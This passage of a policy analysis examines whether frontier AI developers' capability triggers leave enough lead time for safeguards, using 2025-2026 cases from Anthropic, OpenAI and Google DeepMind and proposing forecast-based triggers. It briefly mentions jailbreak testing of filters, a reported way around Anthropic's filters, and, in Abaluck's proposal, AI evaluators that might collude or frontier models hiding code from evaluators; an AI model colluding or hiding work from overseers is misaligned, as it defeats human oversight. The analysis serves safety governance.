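| Google DeepMind, from February 2025 | Regular tests, with extra ones for exceptional models | Alert threshold, still based on the gap between tests | None | Misuse safeguards before general release; the rest set by the response plan |
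| OpenAI, High | Tests before release or major internal use | None with a fixed size | None | Security during development; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same, plus tests during development if forecasts justify them | None with a fixed size | None | During development |
| Clymer and colleagues' proposal | Signs of research automation | No fixed distance between the thresholds | Over two years for most practices | Before each threshold |

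The companies do not directly explain why they leave out lead times, but they explain why they avoid specifying safeguards far in advance. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not anticipate which measures would suit models far beyond the current frontier. It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI called its detailed safeguards illustrative and expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after finding that Astra might already be Critical.

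There is a good case for this flexibility. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised Anthropic for dropping specific security commitments, but its author changed position during the discussion. The author came to think that promising to build particular measures could waste resources, since nobody knows which will work best.

But this argument applies only to safeguards that nobody can yet describe. Anthropic had built its ASL-3 protections by May 2025 and could have published how long each part took. OpenAI could do the same for its High safeguards. Even a wide range of times would let outsiders check whether a trigger leaves enough time. The figures might also show that some triggers are already too late. That gives a company a reason to keep the figures private, though there is no evidence that this was the motive.

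## How much warning did developers have when models neared a threshold?

Developers do not publish lead times, so the best evidence on whether their triggers fire early enough comes from cases where models neared a threshold. For four cases from 2025 and 2026, enough dates are public to reconstruct the timeline. The public warning ranged from none to about three months, much less than some of the safeguards took to build. Developers who were ready in time had started work before the warning.

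Warning time ends when a model reaches the danger level, but no developer has published that date for any of these models. The intervals below therefore run from the first public warning to the release of the model that needed the safeguard. They are a fair estimate of the warning time for filters on public use, but they overstate it for the security of model weights, which has to be in place well before release.

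### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard combines filters on use with protection of the model's weights against non-state attackers. The company has to apply it once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the weaker ASL-2 standard and warns that coming models may need more |
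| Later, date unpublished | It decides to protect its next most advanced model under ASL-3, whether or not the model turns out to need it |
| 14 May 2025 | It narrows the ASL-3 security requirement |
| 22 May 2025 | It releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 in force |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the early decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the threshold, but it had improved on some tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and the company expected later models to approach the threshold soon. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need several rounds of corrections.

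Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic still didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it activated ASL-3 because it could not rule this out. It reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

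The company also observed that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold. Developers therefore need more time to decide when they have little warning left.

Opus 4 was released 87 days after the February warning. Anthropic's classifiers took more than nine months to get from a working prototype to deployment. Outsiders were already attacking the prototype in August 2024, so the decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in effect to finish and switch on safeguards that already existed in some form. If the company had built its prototype only in February, the classifiers would have been ready in late November at the earliest, six months after Opus 4.

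Parts of the standard were still immature on the day. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls, but it called one of the most important preliminary. That control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Security staff made up 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range that the standard anticipated.

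### The change to the security requirement

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had covered theft by the company's own employees, but it no longer covers "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for employees who have access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the release. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exception covered, but he thought it could cover a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that the company could still claim to be highly protected against organised criminals, who typically break in by taking over an employee's account. Above all, he found the timing suspicious. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If its security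 at the time met only the new requirement, Anthropic might have breached the old one.

Greenblatt acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the stricter requirement for a while with measures too burdensome to keep up, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company then covered temporarily. He did not think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 would be a big problem in itself. He was more concerned that outsiders could see so little and that Anthropic might have broken its policy without reporting it.

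Anthropic had described the change as minor. It argued that model theft is not a large part of the risk from amateur weapon makers, and that the danger from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job does not depend on theft. Greenblatt replied that thieves might take a valuable model for other reasons and let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its AI research. In the activation report, Anthropic promised stronger protection against insiders as part of its preparations for higher security levels.

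Greenblatt's reply is persuasive for automated research, because a stolen model would be useful to the organisations most able to steal it. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for amateur weapon makers, at least while few people have a reason to pass the weights on.

The best available figure for how long such security takes to build is the twenty months between Anthropic's first promise of ASL-3 and its activation. Because of the change, that figure covers only the narrower standard, and how long the original would have taken is unknown.

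### Should Anthropic have defined ASL-4 first?

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", a rule meant to keep its planning one step ahead of its models. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking this promise, because it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model while its policy contained no full definition of ASL-4.

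An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that Anthropic had originally promised to define both the ASL-4 thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" for them before training any ASL-3 model. The current policy lacked these evaluations. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its list of policy versions, but not in the list itself.

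Both sides are partly right. Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy, which requires the board's approval, and it had enough of a definition to conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. But it dropped the part about warning sign evaluations, which are supposed to show that a model is getting close to a threshold. The threshold itself only lets a company judge whether a model has reached it.

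Anthropic has since stopped using its AI Safety Levels for capability thresholds, according to an online summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. Its earlier promise to define each level before reaching the one below it therefore no longer applies.

### OpenAI's biology safeguards

OpenAI gave the clearest advance notice of the four cases. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, meaning they could help a novice make a biological weapon.

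The first model that OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, which it released on 17 July 2025. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The public had 29 days' warning, from a notice that did not mention a date or a model.

Four weeks would not have been enough to build the safeguards the notice describes. OpenAI trains its models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, and monitors every product that uses its most advanced models. If the monitor flags a biology answer as unsafe, it blocks the answer and sends the exchange to an automated review, and if necessary to a person. By the time of the notice, early versions of these safeguards were running on several models below the High level, including o3. OpenAI used those early versions to improve the automated systems and fix problems in the human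 reviews.

Testing the safeguards was slow because few people can both break AI safeguards and tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous. OpenAI had to recruit biologists and people skilled at breaking safeguards, and pair them up for the most sophisticated attacks.

The company also put safeguards in place before it had the most informative evidence, while it was still investing in laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices with harmless tasks of similar difficulty. This was sensible, because such a study could easily have taken longer than the four weeks that remained.

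OpenAI had more warning than the public. It runs its capability tests during training, so it probably had results for the coming models before it published the notice. It has not disclosed when those results first pointed to the High level.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models reached two of the company's alert thresholds in 2025, one for hacking and one for weapons, with very different amounts of warning.

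Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the hacking alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the critical level at which a model can make high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. Google's older tests were little help in judging how close the model was, because the easier ones had become too easy and the hardest was still too hard. Google might have missed the model's progress without a newer set of 48 challenges based on real attacks, in which the model solved six of the twelve hardest.

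In its assessment of versions up to 17 June 2025, Google thought it possible that a model would reach the critical level within a few months. It was drawing up a response plan that included more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. By 1 August, the date of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it had deployed safeguards against hacking. Google therefore reported that safeguards were in place no more than about six weeks after reporting that it was speeding up the work. The model card does not describe these safeguards or explain how much of the work was new.

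This alert came early. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary of Google's document, reports that a model from the next generation still triggered the hacking alert but had not reached the critical level. A developer whose safeguards take a long time to implement needs an early alert, although staff may take the next one less seriously.

The weapons alert gave no warning. In the June assessment, Google had concluded that models developed before the next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach any of the other critical levels, including the one for weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, was so much stronger that Google ran its full tests again. Fifteen experts, seven of them from outside the company, examined how much the model could help an attacker with few resources. They estimated that it helped substantially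 more than web searches with some steps of an attack.

Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. If it had, the alert gave no advance warning. Alert thresholds depend on models improving in fairly small steps, and this single variant may have crossed the whole buffer between the two levels.

Google still released Deep Think with extra safeguards, including blocks on dangerous answers, monitoring by automated systems and experts, and suspension of abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed the argument that these were sufficient before the launch. Google has not published when it began building them, but it must have had much of the system ready or been able to adapt it quickly.

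Securing the weights caused no delay because Google's framework requires only SL2 for this critical level, and the company had already reached it. Anthropic required something close to SL3 for a broadly similar danger. A developer can avoid being late with a slow safeguard by not requiring it, but this doesn't make the weights any safer.

### Anthropic's restricted Mythos model

In 2026, Anthropic had a model that it considered too dangerous to release and no filters good enough to make it safe.

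| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | The press reveals that Claude Mythos exists; by the end of the month, some outside partners are using it |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces that it will not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available |
| 2 June | It extends access to about 150 more organisations and writes that strong enough safeguards have yet to be developed |
| 9 June | It releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new filters |
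| 12 June | A US government order leads it to disable Fable 5 for all customers |
| 30 June | It announces that the government has relaxed the order |

Fortune (2026) had first reported the story in March. According to Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public but gave it to eleven partners, such as Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

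The missing safeguards were filters that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, above all in cybersecurity. Anthropic planned to try them first on a less dangerous model from its Opus series. When it released Fable 5 nine weeks later, Anthropic judged the new filters robust enough for general use. If they detect a request about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

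Part of the speed came from accepting imprecise classifiers. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned them cautiously so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. The older model took over in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but it would have done so most of the time for a biologist.

The nine-week figure applies only to Fable 5, the filtered version. Anthropic never planned a general release of Mythos Preview, and it gave Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the hacking filters, only to vetted defenders. In October 2026, security professionals still had to apply for access to the advanced hacking capabilities.

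Anthropic's public statements during these weeks were a poor guide to how far the work had come. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the necessary safeguards. It released its safeguards a week later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had been attacking the filters in the weeks before the launch, so the filters existed in some form on 2 June. The earlier statement may have meant only that they had not yet passed testing, but anyone who used it to estimate the lead time would have been badly wrong.

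The government's order also cast doubt on when the safeguard "worked". Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the filters. It replied that the method was narrow, exposed only minor flaws that were already known, and gave attackers nothing they could not get from other public models. Access returned at the end of June, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic on the model in the meantime. If a safeguard counts as finished only once the government accepts it, this one took about three weeks longer than Anthropic's date suggests.

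Before Mythos, there was little sign that Anthropic's next model would need such filters. Its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not use classifiers to block hacking requests, and Anthropic described the improvement from that model to Mythos Preview as a "striking leap". The capability therefore arrived before the safeguard, by at least the nine weeks between the announcement and Fable 5, and by more counting from the first internal tests. Until the safeguard was ready, Anthropic limited who could use the model. This kept the capability from the public but could not protect the weights, which already existed.

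### The cases side by side

| Case | First public warning | Release with safeguards | Interval | Had the model reached the danger level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days | Not established |
| OpenAI, biology | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 days | Not established |
| Google, hacking | June 2025 at the latest | Safeguards in place by 1 August 2025 | Up to 45 days from the June assessment | No, nor had a later model |
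| Google, weapons | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None | Not established |
| Anthropic, Mythos | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement |

Unlike the 2025 intervals, the 63-day Mythos interval measures how late the filters were. In the 2025 cases, the developer knew that a dangerous model might be coming, but in April 2026 the model already existed.

None of the intervals would have been long enough to implement a slow safeguard. The longest, 87 days, is less than a third of the time Anthropic's first classifiers took and about a seventh of the twenty months it took to activate ASL-3. A developer that waited for a similar warning before starting work on SL5 would be years late.

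Developers coped because they had already built early versions of their filters and tested them on models that did not yet need them. OpenAI ran its monitors on o3, and Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its ASL-3 classifiers while the classifiers were running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This early work shortens the final stage considerably. It is possible for filters because developers can put them on any model, but they cannot test a shielded data centre without building one.

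The intervals may also overstate how much warning the companies had, because each company decided for itself when its models were nearing a threshold. Greenblatt thought that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold, and that they had much weaker safeguards. OpenAI rated o3 below High, and Google found no weapons alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Greenblatt was right about either model, it became dangerous before its developer's tests gave a warning. His view was an impression rather than a measurement, but the companies' own tests could not settle such questions either.

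### Did the written triggers cause the early action?

Google's hacking alert is the best example of a written trigger that worked as intended. A model reached a score set in advance, and the company drew up the response plan its framework requires and added safeguards while the model was still some way below the critical level. The framework also helped with the weapons alert, since it calls for extra tests of any model that seems exceptionally strong. Without that rule, Google might have released Deep Think based on June's reassuring results.

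Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 depended on both the written rule and staff judgement. In May, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so the rule left it little choice. But the rule did not require the company to prepare in February, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safely below the threshold. It prepared then because staff expected from the trend that the next model would be close. If Anthropic had waited for the rule to apply, it would have had to hold back Opus 4 or rely on temporary measures.

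Under OpenAI's framework, work on safeguards should start once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. OpenAI's notice fits this rule but does not mention it, and the company had begun that work earlier, with models it still considered clearly below High. The rule may have prompted the work, or OpenAI might have done it anyway.

Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was worried about what the model could do to the world's software, and it stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The decision is to Anthropic's credit, but the policy would have allowed the company to release its most dangerous model to date. A less cautious competitor with the same policy could have released such a model without violating it.

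A developer that relies on judgement can respond to dangers nobody wrote down. But outsiders cannot predict what it will decide, and under commercial pressure it can quietly use the same discretion to be less cautious. Anthropic used its discretion to start early on ASL-3 and, a few weeks later, to narrow what ASL-3 required.

### What the missing dates would settle

To calculate a developer's actual response time, outsiders would need to know when a test first showed that a model was close to the threshold, when managers decided to act, when work on each safeguard began, and when the safeguard passed its tests. Companies published almost none of these dates in any of the four cases. They also did not disclose when training produced the weights, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the weights of Opus 4 or Mythos existed before their protection was complete.

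Developers have good reason to announce that they acted early, but little reason to disclose that a safeguard was late if no harm resulted. The public cases therefore probably make developers look better prepared than they usually are.

Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty in the dispute over ASL-3 security by publishing the date on which it concluded that it could not rule out the threshold for Opus 4. If that was before 14 May, the stricter requirement applied for a time, and Anthropic either met it by some means it has not described or broke its policy. Otherwise, the company complied, but it reached that conclusion no more than eight days before releasing the model.

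## Can a trigger act on a predicted capability?

Anthropic's early work on protections for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's biology notice were both based on expectations about future models. A forecast-based trigger turns such expectations into a rule, so that a predicted capability can start work on a safeguard while tests still show nothing alarming. This matters most for safeguards that take years to build.

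### The probability rule

The rule is to act when the probability of reaching the danger level within the response time exceeds a set figure, q. If T is the time until a model reaches the danger level and R is the response time, the trigger fires when

P(T ≤ R) > q.

If the forecasts are well calibrated, so that events given a 20 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time, the developer accepts a probability q that the safeguard will be late. A developer that waits until q reaches 50 percent will be late about half the time.

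This example assumes a response time of 12 months, a q of 20 percent, and a lognormal forecast for T, which means that the logarithm of T follows a bell curve. The danger level is as likely to arrive in less than half the median time as in more than twice the median time. The spread of the curve is its log standard deviation, σ. With σ = 0.5, the true time has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between the median divided by 1.65 and the median multiplied by 1.65.

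On a bell curve, 20 percent of outcomes lie more than 0.84 standard deviations below the middle. The trigger therefore fires when the median forecast falls to

12 × e<sup>0.84 × 0.5</sup> = 12 × 1.52 = 18.3 months.

The safeguard takes a year to implement, but the developer has to start when its best guess is that the danger is still a year and a half away. The extra six months allow for the danger arriving earlier than expected. The table shows how this margin changes with the spread and with q.

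| Spread of the forecast (σ) | q = 50% | q = 20% | q = 10% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no uncertainty) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 16.5 months | 18.1 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 18.3 months | 22.8 months | 27.3 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 27.8 months | 43.2 months | 62.2 months |

A wider spread makes the trigger fire earlier when q is below 50 percent. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 moves the 20 percent trigger from 18 months to 28. Forecasters who know less about when a capability will arrive should therefore start sooner, but developers often treat uncertainty as a reason to wait for more evidence. The row with no uncertainty corresponds to the formula K × 2<sup>−R/d</sup>, which assumes the developer knows exactly how fast its models improve.

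To choose q, a developer can compare the cost of starting too early with the harm from being late. Suppose that starting now costs $40 million more than waiting, and that a late safeguard adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm from being late is $200 million, so starting now is worthwhile if the chance of being late is above

40 / 200 = 20 percent.

If a late safeguard adds a one-in-a-hundred chance instead, q falls to 2 percent. Nobody knows these chances to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't determine q precisely. But it does show that a q near 50 percent makes sense only if being late does little more harm than starting early.

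### Forecasts in company policies

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a forecast-based trigger. It made three basic promises: to secure dangerous models against theft, to restrict their deployment and to restrict their further development. All three applied "if we reach (or are forecasted to reach)" a given level of risk, which was "high" for security and deployment and "critical" for development. The forecast was thus meant to start work on each protection, which had to be in place by the time a model reached that level.

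OpenAI's reason was that many safeguards, such as hardening security, "require adequate lead time to implement". It planned to study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale and to use the results in an internal "preparedness roadmap". Its Preparedness team would report monthly to company leaders and the board, with early warnings where necessary.

In one of the framework's invented examples, the team discovers a much better way of prompting a model and updates its estimates. It now projects that hacking ability will become critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. An advisory group and the chief executive agree, so OpenAI stops training that model until safeguards are in place and strengthens its security against theft. A developer that needs eight months to respond would normally be two months late after such a forecast, but the pause prevents this because the model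 cannot reach the critical level while its training is on hold.

But the framework had no equivalent of q. A capability might count as "forecasted" at a 10 percent chance or only at a 90 percent chance, and OpenAI didn't specify how far ahead to forecast. Staff could have disagreed about whether the trigger had fired even if they agreed on every estimate.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept the forecast wording only for the Critical level. Models that have reached that level or "are forecasted to reach" it need additional safeguards during development. For the High level, the closest remaining rule is that work starts when a model "appears likely to cross" the threshold. If "likely" means more than 50 percent, OpenAI would start work early enough in only about half of cases, and a more uncertain forecast would not make it start any earlier.

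In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of Astra because it was uncertain about a model that already existed, not because it had forecast a future capability. Once it had determined that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, instead of only during tests and reinforcement learning. It did this more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. Acting on a suspicion avoids waiting for a conclusive test, but gains no time before the model exists.

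Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, also refers to expected progress. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The acceleration counts if the company can "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

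The word "expect" could let the trigger fire months earlier, because a doubling can be observed only after it has happened. It could also decide a close case. METR estimated that the acceleration at Anthropic was just under 2x, with a confidence interval that included values above and below 2x. METR's baseline differs from Anthropic's, but a company that relied on observation alone would probably face similar uncertainty.

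Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in July 2026. Steady progress now doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasons that AI may only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, in which case the trend might continue without accelerating.

Meeting the threshold also places only conditional duties on Anthropic. It must get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of its risk report. If it has built such a model, or "will imminently develop" one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development until it can make a strong safety argument. A similar duty applies if every competitor that will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures. Anthropic doesn't say how many months "imminently"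 means, so outsiders can't check whether the forecast leaves enough time to implement any particular safeguard.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its required sixfold buffer with informal staff forecasts of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities. It said the science of evaluations was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. An informal forecast can take new evidence into account, but it is harder to check than a fixed number.

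### Forecasting duties in law

The EU's AI Act already contains a trigger that can fire before a model meets a threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk "or it becomes known that it will be met". Regulators presume that a model meets this condition if its training exceeds the Act's computation limit.

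If a training run will take four months and the company knows on the first day that it will pass the limit, notice is due at least three and a half months before the model is finished. In the probability rule, "known" means a q close to 100 percent. A q that high is workable for a quantity the company controls, but far too high for a dangerous capability, which nobody can know about so far ahead.

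The computation threshold is only weakly linked to danger. In a statement included in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the EU's safety code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, and warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. The notice also does not by itself start work on a safeguard, though it does start contact with the regulator.

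The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to a forecast of capability. It gives companies a way to comply with the Act, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Companies that follow it must describe the safeguards that each of their risk tiers would need, and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that goes beyond the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies have to justify it and explain their assumptions. METR's *safety security framework*, a sample document for companies, has separate headings for forecasting methods and current forecasts.

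A probability distribution for that date is the input the probability rule requires. But the code does not require companies to report the response time, and it sets no q. A company could forecast that it will probably reach a tier in nine months, describe a safeguard that takes eighteen months to build, and still comply with the forecasting duty. Adding a column of safeguard lead times to the forecast would reveal this mismatch.

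American state laws require less. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, as signed in 2025, requires a developer to estimate when a model will reach a dangerous capability. The only forward-looking part of SB 53 is its definition of who it covers, which includes companies that have begun training a model and intend to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### Abaluck's proposal for AI forecasters

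In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI "evaluators" do the forecasting instead of developers. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would build the evaluators and give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. Each evaluator would independently estimate the probability of specific dangerous events within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the developer carries on with its current plans.

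A rule fixed in advance would combine the estimates into one figure, for example by taking the highest of the separate risks. If the figure passed a limit, the developer would have to pause frontier development while people carried out an extensive audit. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. This condition gives the pause a built-in end, which ordinary pledges to pause often lack.

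Each question would need to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. Abaluck gives an invented example about a biological disaster:

| Part of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards |
| Event | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
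| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially |

These forecasts concern harm, whereas the probability rule above concerns capability. Harm matters more, but it is harder to predict because it also depends on attackers and society's defences. Forecasts of harm are also harder to check. If a high forecast leads to a pause, the developer never releases the model as described, and nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. Even without a pause, million-death disasters are too rare to show whether a forecaster who gives them a 2 percent chance is well calibrated.

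Abaluck therefore wants the evaluators to show first that they can predict frequent events, such as release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and minor security incidents. They would have to be compared with skilled human forecasters before regulators relied on them, and he would use human forecasts alongside theirs until they forecast as well as the humans. Success on frequent events would be encouraging, but an evaluator that predicts release dates well may still predict attacks poorly.

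A copy of Claude that could read all of OpenAI's code might pass it to Anthropic, so the evaluators would run on secure machines with no outside connection and release only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. The agency would use models from several sources and hide from developers which ones it had chosen, to make collusion harder. Companies that deliberately hid information could face fines, the loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, criminal charges. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent frontier models from hiding code from the evaluators, and suggests that the evaluators account for that possibility.

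Developers have started to give outsiders access on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The plan includes a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees. These assessors are organisations rather than AI evaluators, and they will assess OpenAI's current systems, but a forecaster would need much the same access.

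The proposal's main gap is its risk limit. Abaluck considers immediate regulatory action necessary if the risk of extinction within a year exceeds 10 percent, and leaves lower limits to later work. Twelve months is long enough for a pause, which a company can begin within days, and for many filters, but too short for preparing SL5. The same evaluators could forecast further ahead for SL5, though with less certainty.

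### Two triggers for one flood

Disaster relief offers a tested way to act on uncertain forecasts. In 2020, the United Nations and its partners agreed in advance which forecasts would release aid for a severe flood on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. A forecast about ten days ahead would start preparations, such as getting payment lists ready, and one about five days ahead would release the money. The ten-day trigger fired on 4 July and the five-day trigger on 11 July, and the UN's emergency fund provided about $5.2 million.

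Part of the money went to more than 23,000 households, which each received about $53 by mobile phone. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared recipients with similar households that received nothing. The recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on costly terms. The study was not a randomised trial, and it mainly compared early payment with no payment, so it shows that the programme helped but not how much of the benefit came from paying early.

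The design works because preparing a payment list for a flood that never comes wastes some staff time, while paying thousands of families uses up the fund. The agencies could therefore prepare on an early, uncertain forecast and wait for a later, more reliable one before paying. Without the preparation, five days would have been very little time to reach so many households.

SL5 also divides into a long preparation step and a shorter activation step. The table applies the probability rule to each step, using the earlier figures of 44 months for an unprepared developer and 8 months for a prepared one. Both rows assume a q of 20 percent and a spread of 0.5.

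| Step | Response time | Fires when the median forecast is |
|---|---|---|
| Start preparing for SL5 | 44 months | 67 months away |
| Activate SL5 | 8 months | 12 months away |

A developer that expects to need SL5 within five and a half years should therefore already be preparing. If its median forecast is three years and it has not started, it has about a 66 percent chance of being late, far above the 20 percent it meant to accept. Activation can wait until the median is a year away, by which time test results should have narrowed the forecast.

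A developer could also split the preparation step. Drawing up designs, choosing a site and talking to chip makers cost little compared with construction, so this work could begin at a q of 5 percent and construction at 20 percent. Anthropic makes a similar suggestion for automated research, where earlier or more easily measured thresholds might sensibly trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards.

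The Jamuna floods regularly, so forecasters can compare decades of predictions with what the river did. But AI models reach a given danger level for the first time only once, so AI forecasters have to build their track record on other questions.

### Disputed and convenient forecasts

A forecast is easier to dispute than a test score. Two competent forecasters can look at the same evidence and give probabilities of 10 and 30 percent, on either side of a q of 20 percent. Executives who would rather not spend the money can then choose the lower number. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them, and their doubts about those estimates apply to capability forecasts too.

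Measurements near a threshold can be just as inconclusive, though, as they were for Opus 4. A developer can also reduce disputes over forecasts by deciding beforehand who will make them and how to combine them, for instance by taking the median of five outside forecasts. Koessler and colleagues' caution is still a good reason to match the action to the quality of the forecast. They suggest that crossing a risk limit could oblige a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests. A forecast could trigger steps like these automatically, along with low-effort preparation, while a disruptive step such as a pause would first go to a review with a fixed deadline.

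Manipulation is the more serious objection, because the forecaster may be the company that has to pay. In the worked example, the trigger fires at a median of 18.3 months. If the company reports 24 months instead, the probability of reaching the danger level within a year drops from 20 percent to about 8, and the trigger does not fire. The company could also keep the median at 18.3 months but claim a spread of 0.25, which would lower the probability to about 5 percent. Unintentional overconfidence would have the same effect.

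Among the remedies that Koessler and colleagues list for convenient risk estimates are outside assessors, checks by regulators and splitting the estimate into parts. For a biological attack, separate assessors might judge how much a model helps with each of five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the weapon. No single assessor then controls the result. But if the probabilities are multiplied together and all five assessors lean the same way, their errors build up. Five estimates that are each a tenth too low give a total that is

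1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41 percent too low.

Splitting therefore works best when the assessors do not all depend on the same company for their income.

Publishing forecasts, including their spread, would let outsiders compare them with later events and stop trusting a company that repeatedly predicted slower progress than it achieved. Because such a record takes years to build, a developer should also keep its measured trigger and act on whichever fires first. A forecast can then make work start earlier but never later. Even a dishonest forecast would leave the public no worse protected than with measured triggers alone, provided that nobody uses a reassuring forecast to justify less testing.

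### What a false alarm costs

With a q of 20 percent, four out of five alarms will be "false" in the sense that the danger level does not arrive within the response time. In most of these cases, the safeguard is early. In the worked example, the safeguard is ready after 12 months and the danger level arrives after a median of 18.3, so the safeguard typically sits unused for about six months. There is about a 29 percent chance that it sits unused for more than a year.

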